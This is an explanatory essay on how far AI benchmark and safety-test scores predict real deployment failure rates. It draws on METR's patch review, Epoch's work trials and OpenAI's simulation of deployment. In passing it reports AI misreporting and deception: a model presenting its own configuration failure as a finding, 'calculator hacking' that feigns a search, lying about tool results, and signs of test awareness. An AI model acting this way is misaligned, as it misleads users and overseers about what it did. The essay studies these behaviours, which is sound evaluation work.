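Benchmark scores are so closely related that a few of them predict most of the others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the cells empty. They described each model by two numbers, gave each benchmark its own weights for those numbers, and used these to estimate the missing scores.

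Given a model's scores on only five benchmarks, the method predicted its remaining scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a test on 27 models that used only data from before each model's release, plus five of its own scores, the median error was 4.83 points. The completed table also preserved 92.1% of the rankings between pairs of models on the same benchmark, allowing for differences of up to five points.

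An error of four points matters more for a failure rate than for a ranking. If a model's true score is 96% and the prediction is 92%, the predicted failure rate is 8%, twice the real rate of 4%. The public scores also came from developers and outside testers who ran the benchmarks in different ways.

The cause of this agreement is less clear. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses largely reflects a model's size, since larger models do better on most tests. He built a statistical model that separates size from capability. It predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than an earlier method that derived capabilities from benchmark scores without properly separating the two. He also points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, for instance to file their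 taxes, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

All of these studies use test scores to predict other test scores. If two numbers account for most of the differences between models on 133 varied tests, they probably also help predict which model will do better in a law firm. But the level of risk can't be inferred from agreement between measures. SAPS II and a newer score sorted the patients of Finnish, Estonian and Swiss ICUs in much the same way, yet SAPS II predicted more than twice as many deaths, and it took the count of actual deaths to show which score was closer.

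### What counts as a failure, and out of how many?

Even a figure that looks like a failure rate may have an unexpected denominator. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, which doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were false.

The figure comes from a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 difficult questions. Models answer without a search tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The definition is:

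hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. To find the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, we multiply the hallucination rate by the share that it did not get right. For example, if GPT-6.2 Astra answered two thirds of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on about 20% of all the questions.

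Three models from the original study show how much the denominator matters. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers that were right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

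Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three models. But among answers that were clearly right or wrong, its answers were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. It was wrong on fewer questions overall because it answered far fewer. Which column matters depends on the deployment. A firm with someone to handle unanswered questions might prefer a model that often declines to answer, but a person who sees only the answers needs the last column.

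The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 30/60, or 50%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the old model declined and still gets 30 wrong, the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

Low rates need the same care. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these figures imply that the model answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, so most models scored lower than before even though the models themselves had not changed. Easier questions would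 have changed all these rates again.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure, and pass-or-fail marking gives every failure the same weight. If a legal assistant fails on 5 of 100 tasks, the failures could be five wrong dates in internal notes or five confidential files sent to the other side. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used.

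Yu and colleagues also classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing for dangers that researchers already understand, and found that only 72 included a statement of the risks they left out. A model could pass every item and still fail in a way that nobody had thought to test. An average across kinds of harmful request also doesn't reflect how often real users make each kind.

### The case for a single number

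An aggregate score can be useful for comparing models even if it does not estimate a risk. Artificial Analysis states that its index may not apply directly to every use, but considers it the most useful summary available for comparing language models. A buyer choosing among dozens of models needs some way to draw up a shortlist, because testing all of them on the firm's own work would be expensive.

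Combining tests can also give a better measure than using one. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. The time horizon is itself a test result, so this doesn't show how well the scale predicts success at work, but it suggests that an aggregate is less affected by the peculiarities of a single test.

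Small differences between models still need caution. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, has 66 tasks. If those were a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 64% would have a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of luck on each task but does not add tasks. The uncertainty in the difference between two models is often smaller because both attempt the same tasks, but it has to be calculated from their results. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

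McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, distinguish between using benchmarks as a shared way to compare methods in research and using them as evidence for decisions about real use. They examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making such a decision. They rated all 26 as carrying significant risk on at least one of five criteria, which include how comprehensive the benchmark is and how long it stays reliable. The ratings depend on expert judgement.

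They do not want every benchmark redesigned for decisions, because the two purposes can conflict. Publishing the questions lets researchers see where a model fails and repeat the test, but developers may then train on the answers, deliberately or not, which inflates scores. Keeping the questions private protects the scores but limits outside scrutiny. One compromise is to publish some of the questions and compare scores on the public and private sets. When Artificial Analysis did this with AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

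## How well do benchmark scores match results in real use?

Few studies compare models' benchmark scores with the results of the same models' work in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

SAPS II predicted far too many deaths in Norway, and refitting it corrected the total. Users could also correct benchmark scores if they were too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, so the important question is how much the gap between scores and real results varies.

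### Patches that pass the tests

The best evidence comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer, who looks after the code, decides whether to merge the patch (accept it into the project).

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two verdicts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches covered 95 of the problems, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

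Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. On average, the share of problems with an acceptable patch was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a passing patch, which implies that the maintainers accepted about 100 of the 265.

If a test pass meant that a maintainer would accept the patch, the expected number of acceptances would be 265, and the observed-to-expected ratio would be about 0.38. That ratio understates the quality of the AI patches, because maintainers also reject good work. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If the AI patches had been as good as the human ones, the maintainers would have accepted 180 of the 265, which raises the ratio to about 0.55.

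The higher ratio is right only if the maintainers were equally strict with both kinds of patch. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which are now part of the projects' code. But METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that patches include tests, which helped the models. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could be between about 54% and 80%, so the ratio could be between about 0.5 and 0.7.

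Both ratios leave out the patches that failed the tests, and maintainers might have accepted some of those. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in such benchmarks can reject valid solutions because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. The maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on one problem. If that rate held for the roughly 210 failures, about 8 more patches would have been acceptable, and the first ratio would rise from 0.38 to 0.41.

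Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not fix the reported problem or because they broke other code, so the test result was wrong. Other rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so they met the tests' definition of success but not the maintainers'. Under a more lenient definition, which counts any passing patch that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the first ratio is about 0.57.

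Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style. That is a fair defence of the models, but it also means the ratio would change with the instructions, which makes the ratio less useful as a general correction.

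### Would a correction factor work?

Someone who relies on SWE-bench could correct for this by multiplying each score by 0.38. A model with a score of 60% would then have a predicted acceptance rate of 23%. The correction would work if the ratio stayed about the same for other models, other projects and later years.

The evidence is compatible with a constant ratio of acceptances to test passes over time. METR found that the gap between the two, adjusted for the human baseline, widened by 9.6 points a year. A fixed ratio of 0.55 would also have widened the gap, from 14 points to 30, because the share of problems with a passing patch rose from 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest. Over 15 months, that is roughly 12 points a year. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and it falls to 4.1 points a year among models that were the best available when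 they came out.

The gap varied more between projects. It averaged 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which patches were sampled. However, a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project is unusually demanding or that person is. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants its patches merged into pytest, because they have to meet that maintainer's standards either way.

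Models differed too. METR also expressed the results as time horizons, here for a success rate of 50%.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
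| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when code is graded by tests, but ties for last when maintainers review it. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The time horizons are rough because METR had to extrapolate from a set with few very short or very long tasks. Still, a correction that depends only on the test score can't fix the change in ranking. It would predict nearly the same acceptance rate for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose test scores are close, just as a refitted SAPS II equation still gives the same risk to any two patients with the same points.

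### Equal scores, unequal work

A larger discrepancy appeared when the research group Epoch AI tried models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the study of data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

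Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, although Astra was slightly ahead, 169 to 166, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors were nearly level on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%.

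Two models that were three index points apart tied at work, while a pair with nearly equal index scores showed a wide gap. No formula based on the index alone could produce both results. But there were only 11 tasks, so a gap of 17 points could come from just two tasks on which one model got almost everything right and the other almost nothing.

The kind of work probably explains part of it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points behind on the index's software benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put the newer pair in the opposite order from Epoch's. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but called the model bad at software engineering.

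The 65% figure is the share of marking-scheme items that the output satisfied, not a success rate, even for Epoch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected the output for every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report can satisfy most of a marking scheme and still be unusable because of one such mistake.

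The zero acceptance rate applies only to the tasks tested, and the choice of those tasks makes it look somewhat worse than Epoch's overall experience. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In the November round, two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

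### Do better scores still mean more useful models?

Models with higher benchmark scores have generally done better in real use too. In METR's study, later models with higher test scores also did better with maintainers, although GPT-5 did not fit the pattern. The Remote Labor Index shows a similar improvement in freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional and count a success only if the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. GPT-5.5 has since reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 has reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 has reached 15.8%.

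Even so, Fable 5, the best model on the index, fell short of the professional standard on more than five projects in six.

Public benchmarks may become less useful for ranking models when developers can train on similar questions. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, publishes a leaderboard for GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional tasks from 44 occupations. The leaderboard lists each model's score on the original public tasks beside its score on Mercor's extended version.

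| Model | Public version | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The scores could have fallen simply because Mercor's tasks are harder. The change in order is more interesting, because Fable 5 moves from last to first. Comparing two tests can't show which order is right for real work, but two of the models also appear in the freelance results, where Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8. Mercor's version puts those two in the same order as the freelance projects, and the public version reverses them. One pair of models is weak evidence, but buyers should want this kind of check.

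### When a person uses the model

In all these studies the model worked alone, but in many deployments a person asks the model questions and acts on the answers. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised trial from the University of Oxford, tested this kind of use with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios and had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they liked. Doctors had decided the correct answers in advance.

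The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the same descriptions directly. People who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Dividing the users' results by the models' gives ratios of at most 0.36 for conditions and 0.79 for actions. So no single correction factor would have worked for both questions, even with the same models, people and medical situations. Users often left out important details when describing the situation to the model, and did not always adopt its correct suggestions.

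All three models are now far behind the best available, and a newer one might be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages are a poor guide to medical chatbots today. The difference in design still matters, because a test that gives the model a complete description leaves out the step where the user has to provide one.

People can also improve the results. A programmer who reviews a flawed patch and sends it back may get one that a maintainer would accept. The failure rate of a deployment therefore depends on how much checking people do, which a score for the model alone cannot include.

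### Predicting success task by task

Even with better outcome records, an average score would not distinguish easy requests from hard ones. If a model scores 80%, the average gives every request the same 80% chance of success, whether it is trivial or nearly impossible, so its AUC is 0.5. Intensive care scores do much better because they use facts about each patient. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a comparable approach for tasks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

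They wrote 18 rating scales for what a task demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or identifying relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 and above. They also gave each question a percentage for how hard its answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%.

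The language model GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The ratings depend on the question, not on how the tested model answers it. In this respect they resemble SAPS 3 more than SAPS II, whose points can reflect the care given by the unit itself.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on how many of the questions are hard. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the score would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

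Each AI system has its own statistical model, trained to take a question's 19 ratings and return the probability that the system will answer correctly. The ratings correspond to a patient's measurements in intensive care scoring, and the model corresponds to the equation that converts those measurements into a risk. Because each system has its own equation, this approach is closer to the regional versions of SAPS 3 than to the global one.

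The table gives the average results in three increasingly difficult tests. In the hardest, Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks from training and predicted success on them. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped questions by predicted probability, took the gap between the predicted and actual success rates in each group, and averaged the gaps. The right-hand columns give the results for a rival method, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question.

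| Questions used for testing | AUC, demand ratings | Calibration error, demand ratings | AUC, language model | Calibration error, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 1 point | 0.84 | 4 points |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 0.79 | 8 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 0.69 | 12 points |

On familiar questions, the demand ratings rank about as well as SAPS 3 did on its original patients. They rank less well on new benchmarks, but the probabilities remain well calibrated. Training is also quick once the ratings exist, taking about four seconds for each AI system, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the rival method.

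Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were harder to predict. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate system in the study, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the question set had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest systems fail. The best systems of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so the original questions would show even less about where they fail.

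How much a calibration error of four points matters depends on how often the system fails. GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, and its calibration error on new benchmarks was 6 points. That error is tolerable for planning how many answers someone will have to check, but it would make the prediction nearly useless for a system that fails 2% of the time. Predictions that are too high for one benchmark and too low for another can also cancel out in an average over many benchmarks.

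This study still used scores on benchmark questions as its outcome. Equations trained on such scores would predict whether a patch passes its tests, not whether a maintainer accepts it.

The law firm could check such predictions against its lawyers' verdicts on a sample of its own requests. Suppose it rates 100 requests, and the predicted chance of success is 95% for 60 of them, 80% for 30 and 40% for 10. The expected number of failures is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. If the lawyers reject 24 of the answers, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.6. If rejections are more frequent than predicted at every level of difficulty, the firm can refit the equation. But if 20 of the 24 rejections come from the 60 requests rated easiest, the ratings omit something that matters at this firm, perhaps its rules on citing cases, and the firm needs to add it.

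## Can safety test scores be converted into failure rates for a deployment?

A law firm can check a predicted failure rate against 100 answers because ordinary mistakes are fairly common, but safety failures are much rarer. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, produced harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies, so a sample of 100 would probably contain none. Checking a forecast of a rate this low requires a very large number of real conversations, which usually only the developer has.

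Williams and colleagues checked this at OpenAI. They used traffic from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and tried two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave after release. One converts the score on an existing safety test into a predicted rate of misbehavior. The other replays real conversations using the new model.

### Refitting a safety test

The safety test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies. A model's score in each category is the percentage of its replies that break OpenAI's content rules, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes that model's tests and safeguards, warns that these error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" (real use after release).

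To convert the scores, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each category of content:

log(production rate) = α × log(test score) + β

This has the same form as recalibrating a severity score, with slope α and intercept β. If α is 1, doubling the test score doubles the predicted rate. If α is 0, the test score has no effect on the predicted rate, and if α is negative, a worse test result predicts a lower rate.

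The Norwegian refit of SAPS II used about 20,000 patients, whereas each equation here is fitted to three data points, one each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A line fits any two points exactly, so estimating α and β leaves only one degree of freedom to check the fit. A 95% confidence interval for the slope would extend 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two in a large sample.

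Sexual content shows what can go wrong. GPT-5.2 had the best test result of the three models, with 3.9% of replies unsafe, but the highest production rate, at 88.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.1 had the worst test result, 6.6%, and the lowest production rate, 53.0. GPT-5 was in between on both, with 5.4% and 69.4. With natural logarithms, scores in percent and rates per 100,000, these figures give approximately:

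log(production rate) = 5.81 − 0.96 × log(test score)

The slope is negative, so GPT-5.4's relatively bad score of 6.7% led to a low forecast of 53.9, but the observed rate was 110.2. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative. This may be because the test collects conversations in which older models failed. A new model may handle those conversations better and still fail more often in others.

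The table gives results for all nine categories in the test. All figures except the test scores are rates per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecasts come from the second method.

| Category | Unsafe on the test | Forecast from refitted test | GPT-5.2's observed rate | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
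| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

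No single conversion works across these categories. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the violence test was about 1,230 times the rate at which it produced graphic violence in production, but for sexual content the ratio was only 61. It failed the violence test more often than the sexual content test, yet in production sexual content was eight times as common. The test scores don't account for prevalence, which is how often users make each kind of request.

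A score of zero causes a different problem because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore added half a failure to each count before fitting. For non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud, that half failure produced a forecast of 0.7, but the observed rate was 16 times higher. For extremism, the three earlier models had also scored zero, so any slope in that equation could only come from differences in the number of test conversations.

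Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have given better forecasts overall than the refitted test did. GPT-5.2's rate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate in five of the nine categories. In the other four, the refitted test was closer by at most 1.3 per 100,000.

This is one release, and a fit to more models might do better. But older data points go out of date because OpenAI keeps changing its policies, graders and test conversations. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards. The scores can also contain marking errors. OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on hate and found that it was caused by requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

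### Replaying real conversations

The alternative, deployment simulation, needs no conversion because it estimates the production rate directly. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from GPT-5.2's traffic, Williams and colleagues went through five steps:

1. They drew a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted everything after it.
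2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply against fixed descriptions of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given kind was the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marked replies from real conversations with GPT-5.4, to show how accurate the forecasts had been.

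If 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies contain hate, the forecast for deployment is also 25 per 100,000. A random sample of real conversations contains each type of request in roughly the right proportion, so nobody has to sort requests into types and reweight the results. But the sample reflects what users asked the old model, and they may ask for different things once a new model arrives.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcome.

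### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. The nine categories and three releases give 27 changes to predict. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 of them, and the safety test for 16. Of the 13 changes in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got 12 right and the safety test got 7.

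Three of the test's six misses among the large changes were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not indicate a rise or a fall. Without extremism, the gap is much smaller, with simulation right on nine of the ten large changes and the test on seven. The three misses still count against the test because the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed at zero. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the test nine times, so neither did much better than guessing.

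The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had only one real case to find. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues say the audit would have found it before release, but they ran the audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### How far off were the rates?

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is high, but correlation, like the AUC, does not measure calibration. The wide spread between categories also raises the correlation. In GPT-5.4's traffic, invented facts were about 150 times as common as signs that the model thought it was in a test, so a forecast could be off by a factor of two and still rank them correctly.

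OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error is either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate in fact more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

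To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched those in real use, any remaining gap in the rates had to come from the simulation itself or from chance. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

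A developer can run the same check before a release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6, a third below its observed rate of 56.0, so the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was probably too low as well. Scaling that forecast up by the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer to the observed 63.4. The correction also helps for violence, where it raises the forecast from 11.5 to 13.8, almost exactly the observed rate. But it makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the observed rate was 110.

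Even with a perfect simulation, failure rates would be hard to predict because they change over time. The rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but now think that the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

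### Was simulation better than assuming no change?

Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that simulation would forecast rates better than assuming each rate was unchanged from the previous model. The GPT-5.4 results did not support this. Simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average (P = 0.66).

That average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed number of failures, so a miss in a common category can cost far more than one in a rare category. Three categories dominate the result:

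| Category, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's observed rate | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI could have used simulation to foresee a threefold rise in lying about tools, which it could not have done by assuming no change. In the other two cases, simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate rose. A developer who saw all three forecasts before release would have had no obvious way to tell which one to trust.

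Williams and colleagues defend the method by citing the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of them. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those that do. In the nine categories with smaller changes, simulation had the smaller error in only three.

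A second hypothesis was that simulation would beat the refitted safety test. It did in six of the nine shared categories, and its average score was better (P = 0.047). The P value comes from swapping the two methods' results within categories. Of the 512 possible combinations of swaps, 24 gave simulation an advantage at least as large as the observed one.

Nearly all of that advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In these categories the refitted test had a negative slope or started from a score of zero, which made it a weak baseline for comparison. The gap between the two methods was smaller for harassment, violence and self-harm.

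The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not beat the refitted test by more than chance could explain (P = 0.13). After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the refitted test much more clearly (P = 0.006), but the team then found a mistake in its calculations for that test, and correcting it raised the P value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

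Another correction weakened the result for their own method, simulation. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Correcting the figure moved simulation from slightly ahead of that assumption on average to slightly behind it.

The changes after release did not improve every forecast. In the system card it published with GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, further from the observed rate of 63.4.

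### What do the observed rates count?

The observed rates are themselves based on an AI grader's judgements. When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can be badly wrong about the total. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are harmful and the grader catches all of them, but it also flags one in 10,000 harmless replies. It reports about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate. If it makes the same mistakes on simulated conversations, the forecast will also be about 20 per 100,000, and the method will look perfectly calibrated.

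OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier system cards, but their quality varies. The GPT-5.6 card notes that the grader for fabricated facts is known to produce more false alarms. That grader looks for claims the model presents as true although its private reasoning suggests otherwise, so it also depends on that reasoning being candid.

The rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that uses the models directly, and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A company that builds its own product on GPT-5.4 could have quite different rates. The rates also exclude failures too rare to appear in the sample, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

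### Later releases

OpenAI kept using the method, but its next two forecasts for ChatGPT add little evidence about accuracy. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. It instead replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with the observed rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. This comparison tests how realistic the simulation is, but not whether a new model's users will behave like the old one's.

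The same card puts less weight on absolute rates. It compares simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, with simulated GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both equally cancel out. In this comparison, sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI reported any change with a P value below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change would seem to have changed.

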